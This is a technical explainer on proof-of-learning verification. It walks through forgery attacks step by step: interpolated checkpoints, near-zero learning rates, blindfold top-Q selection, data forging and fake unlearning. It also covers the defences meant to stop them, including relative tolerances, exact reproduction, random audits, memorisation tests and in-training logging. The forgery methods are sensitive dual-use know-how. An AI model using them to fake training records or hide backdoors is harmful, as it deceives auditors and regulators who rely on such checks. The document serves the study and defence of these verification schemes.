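They are right that the verifier should set k. But k = 100 was hardly weak by the standards of 2021, when Jia and colleagues presented one checkpoint per epoch, or k = 390, as a convenient choice. A smaller interval also requires a lot of storage. For a standard ResNet-50, which has roughly 24 million weights at four bytes each, a 200-epoch record with k = 10 would take about 750 GB.

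Fang and colleagues also object that Zhang and colleagues' forger knows δ, which the verifier has no reason to reveal. This objection is weaker, because Fang and colleagues' own threat model gives the forger both δ and Q. They did reproduce Attack II in some settings. With δ at 0.008, its errors stayed below the tolerance on both datasets.

A forgery that passes at δ = 0.008 can still require a lot of computation. If the starting weights are as far from W_T as an unrelated model's, gaps of 0.008 require at least 125 intervals, or 12,500 steps at k = 100. That is about five times the break-even limit that Zhang and colleagues calculated. Sorting the starting weights reduces the distance, but it would have to cut the distance to about a fifth to bring the number of steps down to that limit.

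The disagreement about cost comes down to the second-order gradient. Fang and colleagues count in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the model on a batch once. An ordinary gradient takes about three. When they timed the code that Zhang and colleagues had released, differentiating the gradient took more than 20 times as long as computing it, which they enter as 40 forward passes. With n rounds of tuning, a forged interval of k steps then costs at least

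(43n + 1)k forward passes

Neither paper compares this figure with the 78,000 honest steps. With n = 10, a forged step takes 431 forward passes, about 144 times as many as the three for an honest step. At that rate, around 540 forged steps, not 2,516, would take as much computation as the 78,000 honest ones.

This conflicts with the times that Zhang and colleagues measured. They found that Attack II broke even with training at 3,000 steps on CIFAR-10, but if a forged step took as long as 144 honest ones, those steps would have taken more than five times as long as training. Batch size, which neither count includes, may partly explain the difference. The forged batches contained ten images and the honest ones 128, so a gradient on a forged batch requires much less arithmetic, although a GPU processes small batches less efficiently. The number of tuning rounds in the timed runs matters just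 as much. The published figures don't settle whether the true limit is closer to 540 steps or 3,000. Attack II needed 1,500 steps to pass on CIFAR-10, so it would not count as a spoof if the limit was 540.

This objection is weaker against Attack III. Fang and colleagues estimate that it takes 43n + 1 forward passes for a whole interval, or 431 with ten rounds, compared with 300 for an honest interval of 100 steps. The forger could then fit about 540 intervals into the compute budget, more than the 300 intervals that Zhang and colleagues measured. Fang and colleagues mention Attack III only briefly, as a more efficient version of Attack II with the same performance, and their objection about k and δ applies to it too.

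### Why the tolerance was the weak point

Only Attack I tested the claim that training is hard to invert. It required constructing a real training step that led to the stolen weights, and it failed. Attacks II and III do not invert training. Their forged images do not produce the next checkpoint, and the verifier accepts the interval only because that checkpoint is close enough to the previous one. These forgeries can therefore work even if Jia and colleagues are right in their conjecture that root-finding takes at least as much computation as training.

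The same goes for the assumption by Chang and colleagues that finding data for a chosen update takes more computation than running the update once. By either count, a step of Attack II does take more computation than an honest step, but a forger who needs only a few thousand steps can still do less computation in total than an owner who trains for 78,000.

Fang and colleagues trace the problem to a fixed tolerance, δ. A forger can make both the logged and recomputed updates much smaller than δ, so their difference is also smaller than δ, even if they point in unrelated directions. The only purpose of the altered images is to keep the recomputed update small. Since the prover also supplies the learning rate, a forger can get the same result without altering any images by logging a rate close to zero.

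## How did interpolated checkpoints forge one almost for free?

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) described two forgeries that leave the training images unchanged in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, the first version of a paper they later retitled. Both use interpolated checkpoints, which are weighted averages of a random start and the stolen weights. Computing each one takes about one arithmetic operation per weight and no training. The infinitesimal update attack makes the false steps short enough to fit within the tolerance δ, while the blindfold top-Q attack puts them in parts of the record that the verifier never recomputes.

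### Infinitesimal updates

The forger proceeds as follows:

1. Draw starting weights W_0 at random from a permitted distribution.
2. Divide the straight line from W_0 to the stolen weights W_T into n equal gaps, so that checkpoint number i is W_0 + (i/n)(W_T − W_0).
3. Log a learning rate so close to zero that k training steps barely move the weights, and fill in the data and the remaining entries at random.

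Let g be the logged update, meaning the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints, and g′ the update that the verifier gets by recomputing the interval. Both start from the same weights, so the reproduction error is the distance between g and g′. This distance is at most the sum of their lengths:

‖g′ − g‖ ≤ ‖g′‖ + ‖g‖

The forger controls both terms. If D is the distance from W_0 to W_T, the logged update has length D/n, which shrinks as the number of intervals grows. If no gradient is longer than G, the k steps of plain gradient descent at learning rate η give a recomputed update of length at most kηG. The interval therefore passes whenever

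D/n + kηG ≤ δ

This condition doesn't depend on the gradient's direction, and it depends on the data only through the limit G. For ResNet-20, a normalised tolerance of 0.008 corresponds to a distance of about 0.57. The untuned gradients that Zhang and colleagues measured had a length of about 8. With k = 100 and a learning rate of one millionth, such gradients would move the weights by at most 0.0008 per interval. If the forger's random data produced gradients a thousand times longer, the movement could exceed the tolerance, but a learning rate of one billionth would bring the maximum back to 0.0008.

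The batches can therefore come from the owner's dataset, from some other dataset or from a random number generator.

The starting weights pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as often as an honest prover's would, because they are a random draw from the claimed distribution. Every later checkpoint is partly made of stolen weights, but the verifier runs this test only on the starting weights. It couldn't extend the test to later checkpoints, because honestly trained weights soon fail it too.

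A person would find a learning rate of one millionth odd, but the 2021 check just runs the logged settings. A minimum learning rate would block this version of the forgery, but the forger could still use Attack II, which keeps the updates small by altering the images. In outsourced training, the model's owner would normally choose the learning rate, so a worker could not log a false one.

Testing whether the checkpoints lie on a straight line would not help much either. Fang and colleagues note that any sequence with short enough gaps works for the forgery. The noisy sequence that Zhang and colleagues used is one example.

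### Why a smaller tolerance does not help

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on the two image classifiers from the 2021 paper, with 200 epochs and five repetitions. They assumed the strongest possible verifier, one who recomputes every interval. With δ set by hand to 0.008 of the reference distance d_ref, the errors stayed far below the tolerance. They were also smaller than Attack II's, by more than a factor of ten on CIFAR-100. The attack also has no tuning step that could fail to converge.

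A rough calculation suggests that the forger can keep each gap between checkpoints well below the tolerance. Suppose the random start is as far from W_T as an unrelated model, so the normalised distance is 1. Gaps of the full tolerance, 0.008, would cover that distance in 125 intervals. A record as long as the honest run, with 78,000 steps and a checkpoint every 100, has 780 intervals, so each gap is only about 0.0013, or a sixth of the tolerance. These figures are illustrative because the right tolerance depends on the checkpoint interval k, and 0.008 is not calibrated for k = 100.

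Requiring more frequent checkpoints would not help the verifier reject the forgery. It would reduce the honest errors and allow a smaller δ, but it would also shrink the forged gaps. With a checkpoint at every step, the forger has 78,000 intervals, and each gap is about 0.000013. Jia and colleagues measured an honest single-step error of about 0.001 for ResNet-20. A tolerance that accepts honest steps is therefore nearly 80 times as large as the forged gap, so lowering δ enough to reject the forgery would also reject honest provers.

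Fang and colleagues prove that, besides a smallest tolerance δ that still accepts a required share of honest results, there is a largest δ that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If the second value is smaller than the first, no δ meets both requirements. This appears to be the case for ResNet-20 with a checkpoint at every step, because rejecting the forgery would require a δ of around 0.000013, while accepting honest steps requires about 0.001.

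The 2021 paper's rule of thumb sets δ to the average size of a few training updates, which makes forgery easy. An honest run takes an indirect path to W_T, while the forged checkpoints follow the shortest one. If both start equally far from W_T and have the same number of intervals, the forged gaps can't be longer than the average honest gap. So if the verifier averages over typical updates of k steps, δ will be at least as large as the forged gaps.

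A single fixed tolerance δ must also be loose enough to accept the noisiest steps of an honest run. Zhang and colleagues observed that reproduction errors are usually larger early in training than later, when the model has converged, so a δ that accepts the early steps is looser than necessary for the later ones.

So the forger hardly needs to know the tolerance δ. A forger who uses as many checkpoints as an honest prover does would probably pass verification at any δ that honest provers can meet.

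### The blindfold top-Q attack

The 2021 verifier doesn't recompute every interval. Top-Q checking covers only the Q largest changes in each epoch, and Jia and colleagues had warned that a forger could use up these checks with genuine steps at a large learning rate. Fang and colleagues combined this idea with interpolation:

1. Place one checkpoint per epoch at equal distances on the line from W_0 to W_T.
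2. Starting from each of these checkpoints, run k × Q genuine training steps with a large learning rate, saving a checkpoint every k steps. This gives Q valid updates.
3. Fill the rest of the epoch with interpolated checkpoints that lead from the end of the genuine steps to the next epoch's checkpoint. Keep every gap shorter than the shortest of the Q valid updates.

The verifier recomputes the Q genuine changes, finds nothing wrong and never gets to the smaller, interpolated ones.

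Interpolation makes the genuine updates much easier to produce. To hide the single jump in a concatenated record, the forger would need genuine updates longer than the reference distance, about 71 for ResNet-20. Spreading that distance over 200 epochs leaves only about 0.36 per epoch.

How large must the genuine updates be? Suppose an epoch has m intervals, each genuine update has length u, and the epoch has to advance by p. In the worst case, all the genuine steps lead directly away from the next epoch's checkpoint. The forger then has to cover a distance of Qu + p in the remaining m − Q intervals. The resulting gaps are shorter than u if

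u > p / (m − 2Q)

provided that m is larger than 2Q. With k = 10, an epoch has 39 intervals, and for Q = 5 the genuine updates need a length of only about 0.012. At an ordinary learning rate of 0.1, one step with a gradient of length 8 covers 0.8. On these rough figures, the "large" learning rate need not be unusual at all.

That matters because very large steps would make the forged proof more likely to fail. Jia and colleagues found that learning rates well below 1 made little difference to the reproduction error, but a rate of 1 raised it significantly. Even genuine updates might then fail the check. Steps of ordinary size avoid this problem and are less likely to fail a performance test, although the interpolated models might still do badly in one.

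In their experiment, Fang and colleagues gave the forger Q = 5 and made five valid updates per epoch. The verifier always selected those five, and found invalid updates only when it checked more than five per epoch. The forgery needs more than five intervals per epoch, because otherwise five checks would cover them all. With 390 steps per epoch, k must therefore be below 78.

The blindfold attack does not depend on the tolerance δ. Since nobody recomputes the interpolated intervals, their gaps can be longer than δ, and the forgery would work even if the hardware were perfectly reproducible and δ were zero. It would fail if the verifier recomputed one of the false intervals and the result was more than δ away from the next checkpoint. The infinitesimal update attack needs a nonzero tolerance, but recomputing every interval would not expose it, because they all pass.

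A forger who is unsure of Q could combine the two attacks by logging a near-zero learning rate for the interpolated intervals. Any interval whose endpoints are less than δ apart would then pass even if the verifier recomputed it.

### What the forgeries cost

The table gives the compute per checkpoint interval, measured in forward passes. It uses the ResNet-20 run's 390 steps per epoch and the formulas from Fang and colleagues, who count interpolating one checkpoint as one forward pass.

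| Method | Forward passes per interval | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blindfold top-Q (Q = 1) | 3kQ/s + 1 | 1.8 | 78 |
| Honest training | 3k | 30 | 300 |
| Attack II (n = 10 tuning rounds) | (43n + 1)k | 4,310 | 43,100 |

In the blindfold formula, s is the number of checkpoint intervals per epoch. Fang and colleagues define it as the number of training steps per epoch, but their derivation treats Q/s as the share of updates that are genuine, which is correct only if s counts intervals (or if k = 1, when the two counts are equal).

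With k = 100, an infinitesimal-update record as long as the honest run takes 780 forward passes, compared with 234,000 for training. That is 1/300 of the computation, and probably an overestimate, because it counts each interpolation as a full forward pass. An interpolation takes about one operation per weight, but a forward pass takes far more, since an image classifier like ResNet-20 reuses most of its weights at many positions in each of the 128 images in a batch. By the formulas, a forgery at k = 1 would take a third as much computation as training, but most of that also comes from counting interpolations as full forward passes.

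A forged record takes as much storage as an honest one with the same number of checkpoints. But the forger does far less computation, so forging still takes fewer total resources than honest training, which violates the 2021 security condition.

Besides interpolating checkpoints, the forger in the blindfold attack runs Q × k genuine training steps in each epoch of S steps, or a share Q·k/S of the honest training. The verifier recomputes exactly the same share, which is 13% with Q = 5 and k = 10. The verifier can make the forger compute more only by doing just as much additional work itself.

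### Two faults in the check

The infinitesimal update attack exposes a flaw in using an absolute tolerance. Comparing a recomputed update with a logged one is informative only if the updates are longer than δ, the error the verifier will accept. According to Fang and colleagues, both updates should be much longer than δ in an honest interval, but both are much shorter in the forged intervals. A verifier who skipped the recomputation and only measured the distance between neighbouring checkpoints would also accept the forged record.

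In the example with 780 intervals, the recomputed weights hardly move, so the error is nearly 100% of the logged movement. The 2021 check divides the error by d_ref instead, which gives only 0.0013.

*OVIG*, a later paper, warns of a related problem: attacks can exploit generous margins in replay checks based on a single distance between endpoints, especially when the replayed intervals are long. In its experiments, some attacks passed proof-of-learning's checks even when the interval was a single step. Those attackers had a different aim. They carried out the training but nudged the gradients to change how the model behaved on selected inputs.

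The blindfold attack works because a prover who knows the top-Q rule can decide in advance which intervals the verifier will recompute. The rule ranks the changes between checkpoints, and the prover supplies the checkpoints. Fang and colleagues argue that a sound selection rule would have to consider how the updates depend on one another, so that the validity of the selected updates is evidence about the rest. They don't know of such a rule and leave finding one as an open problem. Drawing the intervals at random after the prover has committed to the record, as *SciCheck* does, at least prevents the prover from steering the selection.

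Fixing both faults would not rule out a stochastic spoof, in which every step is valid. Neither attack is a stochastic spoof, because honest training could not have produced the interpolated steps. Fang and colleagues also looked for such a spoof, and in one experiment even let the forger control the optimizer, which their threat model does not allow. The forger trained normally for a few steps, then moved to the combination of recent updates that came closest to W_T, and claimed that a custom update rule had chosen it. With ten such moves per epoch, the distance to W_T fell steadily but was still far from zero after 200 epochs, by which time the forger had used as much compute as an honest trainer.

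*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) also observes that the known forgeries all depend on updates close to zero. This is true of Attack II and the infinitesimal update attack, but not of the blindfold attack, which uses genuine steps. The paper leaves open whether anyone can construct a second, different record for the same model from valid updates of ordinary size.

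Timestamps limit what a thief can do with a forged record. Fang and colleagues point out that if the owner has already published a record, a later one that ends in exactly the same weights will not establish a claim to the model. This protects only owners who published first, and it does not stop a developer from forging the history of its own model, for which no earlier record exists.

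## Can stricter re-execution checks stop these forgeries?

Later schemes try to repair both faults, the fixed tolerance and the predictable choice of intervals, while keeping the 2021 method of repeating parts of the training.

### A tolerance that shrinks with the step

Fang and colleagues proposed a replacement for the fixed tolerance δ. With g again the logged update and g′ the recomputed one, the verifier accepts an interval if

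‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where α is a constant. A forger who makes both updates tiny now makes the permitted error tiny as well.

The rule also limits the angle between the two updates. The vectors g, g′ and g − g′ form the sides of a triangle. With α = 1, g − g′ has to be the shortest side, so the angle opposite it, between the two updates, is less than 60°. With α = 0.1, that angle is less than 6°. Two unrelated directions in 270,000 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an interval with random data fails.

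With α = 1, the rule rejected both the infinitesimal update attack and Attack II. It accepted honest training with small steps: a model trained with a hundredth of the usual learning rate passed in all five runs. However, the verifier in these tests recomputed every interval. A verifier who still used top-Q checking would never apply the rule to the false intervals of a blindfold record.

An α of 1 also leaves room for forgery. A forger could take a genuine training step and then add a push towards the stolen weights that is almost as long as the step. On the rough figures used earlier for ResNet-20, a step covers 0.8 and the stolen weights are about 71 away, so about 90 pushes would cover the distance. Honest errors are about 0.07 per step, so α can't go much below 0.1. Even at 0.1, about 900 pushes would be enough, compared with 78,000 honest steps. This calculation doesn't show that the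 attack would work, since the genuine steps may lead away from the stolen weights and the last one has to land exactly on them. But Fang and colleagues tested the rule only on existing forgeries, not on any designed to beat it.

Fang and colleagues prove that each step has a best tolerance, but they don't give the verifier a way to find it. They argue that the share of honest results within a distance r of their average grows continuously from 0 to 1 as r grows, so for any required share there is a smallest r that reaches it. Calculating that r requires the distribution of the noise, which depends on the prover's hardware and software. They leave open how to construct the best check and whether a forger could get past it.

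### Removing the noise

If a verifier could reproduce every step exactly, the tolerance could be zero. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact reproduction across three NVIDIA GPU models in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer and an auditor both compute each operation with 64-bit numbers and then round the result to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually removes them.

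Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If results are rounded to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one GPU becomes 2, while 2.5001 on another becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding, and the auditor copies it. But copying can also cause errors. If the trainer rounds 2.0001 down to 2, an auditor who gets 1.9999 and also rounds down ends up with 1. So when a result is already very close to a number that the shorter format can represent, the trainer logs nothing and the auditor rounds as usual.

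The method needs an upper limit on how much two GPUs' results can differ in any one operation. Srivastava and colleagues found settings that worked in practice for the standard operations. With these settings, different GPUs produced identical weights when training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million weights).

Exact agreement also lets the parties settle disputes with little computation. Each party stores its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, where each leaf is the hash of a checkpoint and each node above is the hash of its children. The root hash therefore commits the party to all its checkpoints. If the roots match, the auditor has confirmed the whole run. If they differ, the parties compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. For a run with 78,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 comparisons,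 and a judge then has to recompute only one step. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

Under this scheme, the auditor repeats the entire run and accepts no error, so the forged records from 2021 and 2022 would all fail. But the audit requires as much training as the original run. If the auditor repeats only some intervals, the blindfold attack can succeed again, even at zero tolerance.

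The slowdown from making training reproducible on a single type of GPU is shrinking. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that its deterministic training runs 5% slower, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek calls its own overhead minimal. A verifier with the same hardware as the prover may therefore not need rounding logs.

### Choosing intervals at random

Fang and colleagues would like the verifier to check a representative set of updates, meaning one that contains an invalid update whenever the record has one. If a record has exactly one invalid update, every representative set must include it. A rule that always produced a small representative set would therefore have to locate that update before the verifier had recomputed anything.

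Random selection gives a probability instead of a guarantee. Suppose the prover has fabricated a share f of the intervals, and the verifier draws n of them at random. The first draw hits a genuine interval with probability 1 − f. If it does, there is one genuine interval fewer to draw from, so the next draw is slightly more likely to hit a false one. The record therefore passes with probability at most

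(1 − f)^n

To catch 95% of records that are 10% fabricated, the verifier needs 0.9^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 29.

| Share of intervals fabricated | Draws needed to catch 95% of such records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The length of the run doesn't affect these numbers. With a checkpoint every ten steps, 29 draws cover 290 training steps, or 0.4% of the ResNet-20 run.

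Random draws are very effective against the blindfold attack. With k = 10 and Q = 5, only 5 of the 39 intervals in each epoch are genuine, so a forged record has about a 0.2% chance of passing three draws. This assumes that false intervals fail when the verifier recomputes them. Under a fixed δ, a near-zero learning rate could let them pass, so the verifier needs a relative tolerance as well as random draws.

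The draws also have to come after the prover has committed to the record.

### A test of random checks

*SciCheck* combines random draws with a relative error. A scientist publishes the data, architecture and settings before training, and splits the run into segments of 50 steps. At the end of every epoch, the scientist publishes the root of a Merkle tree over that epoch's checkpoints. The verifier then draws segments using a number nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The scientist keeps the drawn segments and deletes the rest, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

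For each drawn segment, the verifier repeats the 50 steps and calculates

error = distance from recomputed end to logged end / distance from start to recomputed end

A forger who skips a segment and logs the same weights at both ends gets an error of exactly 1.

The experiments used three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The forger trained honestly, then skipped the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the run. The verifier sampled ten segments.

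| Share of the run fabricated | Upper bound on passing | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest rate, 22 passes in 45 runs, was for an image classifier. In 21 of those passes, the verifier drew no fabricated segments, so the excess over the bound was mostly bad luck. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which training stopped, whose first 35 steps were genuine. The error was 0.58, below this verifier's tolerance of 0.65, so the segment passed.

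The tolerances were this loose because each verifier repeated segments of their own honest run and set the tolerance to ten times the largest error. For the image classifier, whose GPU operations weren't exactly reproducible, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the logged end of a segment can be off by 84% of the distance the segment covered and still pass. That leaves plenty of room for a forger to add a push to genuine steps, but *SciCheck* didn't test records forged to pass re-execution.

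The scheme also has a statistical detector, which compares 15 or 16 statistics per batch, such as the loss and the gradient's length, with those from the verifier's own training run. It could recognise some kinds of tampering, such as training with falsified labels, which got a higher anomaly score than honest training at least 98% of the time on two of the three networks. But it couldn't recognise fabricated runs. Neither it nor two standard alternatives gave a fabricated run a higher score than an honest one more than 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The forger had filled the gap with copies of genuine statistics plus a little noise. Since the scientist reports the statistics, a cheat could also copy them from a separate honest run.

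Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model, partly because of the detector. Most of this time went into the verifier's own reference run, which also calibrated the tolerance. Rerunning the ten sampled segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, and this check alone was at least as accurate as the whole system.

Drawing segments epoch by epoch is also weak if the total number of draws is fixed. If the total is ten, a scientist who has seen all ten can safely fabricate the rest of the run. *SciCheck* suggests choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that earlier draws can't be used to predict later ones. The protocol also doesn't yet require the segments to join up into one run.

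### Cheap tests on every segment

Random re-execution is weakest when very few segments of a record are false, as when a forger joins two runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider it a better defence against such records to run tests that take little compute on every segment.

These tests come from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), which calls its goal Proof-of-Training-Data. The prover has to show which data produced a model, and the protocol should withstand any feasible forgery, even one that takes more computation than honest training.

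Their main test exploits the fact that a model is temporarily better at the data it has just trained on. For a data point d and checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

If the prover trained on a segment's data between two checkpoints, M should jump at the second checkpoint and then gradually decline. The verifier tests this for every segment, using a sample of 1% of the segment's data. Each sampled point requires about four loss calculations, and each calculation takes about a third as much computation as a training step on that point. The total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the training compute.

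Choi and colleagues found this memorisation pattern in GPT-2 and in three Pythia language models, with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. It was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training. They also forged a record by training GPT-2 for five checkpoints and interpolating the rest. They could choose the interpolated checkpoints so that held-out loss looked normal, but the memorisation pattern disappeared. When they joined two runs, memorisation of the earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join, and the weights changed there by a conspicuously large amount.

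A separate rule prevents the prover from choosing convenient starting weights or tuning data to suit particular weights. The prover hashes the whole dataset together with a random number to get a seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single pixel changes the seed, so a forger who alters an image to suit a certain checkpoint gets different starting weights, and the image moves to a different place in the training order. The rule undermines Attacks II and III and the trick of sorting the starting weights to resemble the stolen ones. Choi and colleagues argued for this protection but did not run the attacks against it.

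The seed rule alone does not stop the infinitesimal update attack. A forger can hash any dataset, take the resulting starting weights and interpolate from there to the stolen model. The verifier also needs the memorisation test and a relative tolerance to catch that forgery.

A forger who instead tries many seeds, hoping that honest training will end near the stolen weights, is unlikely to succeed, though the argument for this is informal. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, and a layer of 64 units has about 10^89 orderings. Training from a random start is equally likely to end in any of these equivalent versions. If they lie far apart, the chance of ending near one particular version is negligible. The argument fails for linear models, where every start leads to the same solution, and Choi and colleagues leave the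 question of when it holds to future work. It also covers only trial-and-error searches, so it doesn't rule out a cleverer stochastic spoof.

The protocol has several acknowledged gaps. The verifier can't test whether the model memorised data that the prover never declared. Adding a lot of undeclared data makes the weights change more over a segment, which can reveal the addition, but small additions and small direct edits to the weights may go unnoticed. Either can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A prover might also hide a large weight change by using a lower learning rate than it reported. Fixing the data order in advance is impossible when the model generates its own training data, as in reinforcement learning.

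### Forging through the training code

Exact replay confirms that a program produced the logged weights, but not that the program trained anything. Baker and colleagues describe a prover who encodes the forged checkpoints in the "training data" and submits code that copies them over the weights. A verifier who runs this code reproduces every checkpoint exactly, so a tighter tolerance or more random draws would not catch the forgery.

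Their remedy is to accept only code with the structure of gradient descent:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

The update rule u must be simple, for instance under 10,000 characters long. The verifier connects the prover's functions, isolates them from each other, and checks the gradient with an independent calculation. The main place left to hide something is then the code that runs the model and computes the loss, so the verifier can focus on inspecting that code. A learning rate close to zero would meet these requirements, so the verifier still needs a relative tolerance.

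Baker and colleagues list further constraints that a verifier could add. The prover might have to supply intermediate results from inside the network, or show that performance improved at the rate that known scaling trends predict. A verifier could also compare a sample of gradients and become suspicious if most were very similar, in order to catch data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction whatever their current values. Nobody is known to have constructed such data. If the verifier can also account for the prover's computing hardware, the prover may have little compute left to produce a forgery. These proposals make forgery harder, but Baker and colleagues call the approach heuristic and expect that new attacks are possible.

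### Checking while the model trains

Liu and Sharma move the re-execution onto the trainer's machine. A recording program runs alongside the training and logs fingerprints of each update's data and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. After an update is logged, a pseudorandom calculation on the log determines whether to challenge it, with a probability of 1% in the tests. If the update is challenged, the program immediately repeats it and compares the results. The outside verifier checks the log's signatures, links and challenge results, but doesn't repeat any training.

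This avoids much of the trouble with noise because the replay uses the same hardware and compiled code as the original step. It also selects each update independently of the others, as *SciCheck* later recommended.

The fingerprint of the weights must be fast enough to compute at every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix with l columns and hashes the result. A change that doesn't affect the result must alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches, so a trainer can't hide a change to just one or two weights. During a challenge, the program compares the fingerprint, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

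Let p be the probability of a challenge, P the number of weights in the model and G the smallest number of weights that a hidden change can alter. Apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, a log with m false updates passes with probability at most

(1 − p × G/P)^m

This bound can be very weak. Suppose the model has 100 million weights and l is 100, so that G is 101. If a change is invisible to the fingerprint and leaves the optimizer state correct, a challenge has about a one in a million chance of finding it. With p = 1%, the guaranteed chance of detecting each false update is only about one in 100 million.

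Most cheating should be much easier to detect. Training on undeclared data normally changes the fingerprint or the optimizer state, so any challenge to a false update would expose it. A run with m false updates then passes with probability 0.99^m, which is 37% for 100 false updates and 5% for 299. In experiments, detection rates for altered data closely matched the theory. Liu and Sharma also tried to change a model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint revealed every attempt.

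The scheme depends heavily on the recording program, which runs on a machine controlled by the trainer suspected of cheating. The proof assumes a cryptographic guarantee that the program ran correctly, but the fast implementation uses obfuscated code that the trainer supposedly can't modify or imitate. Liu and Sharma tested this by having an AI coding agent try to forge a log for eight hours. The agent failed, but they acknowledge that this was not a full security audit. The verifier must also register each attempt and count an aborted run as a failure. Otherwise, a trainer could keep trying until the challenges missed every false update.

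In return, the overhead is low. The recording added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory use for a language model with two billion weights, about 4,000 times as large as the largest model in the *SciCheck* experiments.

### The single false segment

The proofs for these schemes mainly bound the probability that a random check lands on a false segment. Whether that segment then fails the check depends on the tolerance, and the evidence for the tolerances comes from experiments with known attacks. Even with a perfect tolerance, this bound limits only the share of a run that a prover can fake.

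Random checks can miss a forgery that contains very few false steps. The concatenated record from the 2021 paper has just one, where the stolen model replaces a barely trained one. Suppose a forger produces such a record with 780 intervals by doing a tenth of the honest training. A verifier who checks 29 intervals at random has only a 3.7% chance of finding the false one. Liu and Sharma's log has the same problem. If the verifier challenges 1% of updates, a single false update escapes detection 99% of the time. The log contains only hashes of the weights, so the verifier can't look for a suspiciously large jump in them either.

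If the verifier has the weights, measuring every change takes little compute and would reveal a jump of that size, but a backdoor need not cause such a jump. In the *SciCheck* experiments, the chance of checking any given segment was between 1.5% and 12%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of data poisoning at the levels that earlier work found effective, but they spread the altered data evenly over the run. An attacker who could fit all the altered data into one update would face only a single 1% chance of being challenged.

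A better rule for choosing segments would not solve this. If the verifier checks n of N segments, the average chance of selection is n/N, so at least one segment's chance is n/N or lower. A forger who knows the rule can put the false step in that segment. To be 95% sure of catching it, the verifier would have to recompute 95% of the run.

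## Can a valid checkpoint sequence name the wrong training data?

The forgeries described so far all contain false checkpoints. In data forging, a developer who trained a model keeps every genuine checkpoint and lies only about the data. The developer replaces some of the batches named in the record with others that give nearly the same updates, so that a particular training example no longer appears, such as a copyrighted image or personal data that someone has a legal right to have deleted.

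Stricter checks on the checkpoints don't help much, because the checkpoints are real. The starting weights are random and the sequence has no jump. A relative tolerance is a weak defence, since replacing one image in a batch of 128 changes only one of the 128 gradients in the average. In the ResNet-20 run, each image appears in only 200 of the 78,000 steps, and the verifier can't tell from the forged record which steps those are. The developer has also done all the computation for training, so the record isn't a spoof in the 2021 sense.

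### How two batches give the same update

Suppose a model has two weights, and at some checkpoint four examples have these gradients:

| Example | Gradient |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) |
| B | (5, 0) |
| C | (2, 1) |
| D | (4, 3) |

A training step uses the average gradient of its batch, which is (3, 2) both for A and B and for C and D. At a learning rate of 0.1, either batch moves the weights by (−0.3, −0.2). A developer who trained on A and B can name C and D instead, and the verifier will get exactly the logged result. If D's gradient were (4, 3.2), the result would be off by 0.01, and a verifier with a tolerance above 0.01 would still accept it.

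Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, introduced this kind of forging and showed that large batches make it easier. If a batch contains b independently drawn examples, and σ² is the total variance of a single example's update, the batch's average update is more than ε from the overall mean with probability at most

σ² / (bε²)

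Two batches that are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so with a large enough batch size b, almost any two batches are interchangeable. This leads to a proof that, for every tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that a completely separate dataset can forge. The proof assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data, and it doesn't cover a tolerance of exactly zero.

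### Pretending to delete an example

Machine unlearning means removing an example's influence from a trained model. The most reliable method is to retrain without the example, and a training record might seem a good way to prove that the developer did so. But the developer already has a complete record of the original run and only needs to alter the steps that used the example. Thudi and colleagues do this by random search:

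1. Draw a pool of examples from the dataset, leaving out the one to be deleted.
2. Draw M random batches from the pool.
3. Compute the update for each batch, and keep the one that ends closest to the next genuine checkpoint.

In tests with LeNet5 on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, the search had an error of about 10^−6 with 1,000 images per batch. The error stayed below 10^−4 when the pool was restricted to 1,000 images. Batch size affected the error most, and swapping individual images afterwards reduced it only slightly.

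Each forged step takes M gradient computations, one for each candidate batch. With 200 candidate batches and 20 epochs, removing one image takes 4,000 gradient computations, compared with 12,000 for retraining with 100 images per batch. Removing three images separately would take as much computation as retraining, but the developer would keep the old model.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor a training record can prove that a developer has unlearned an example. They argue that an auditor would have to verify that the developer ran a suitable unlearning procedure, and they suggest verifiable computation for this. They don't determine how much error a verifier should accept, though the practical threat depends heavily on it.

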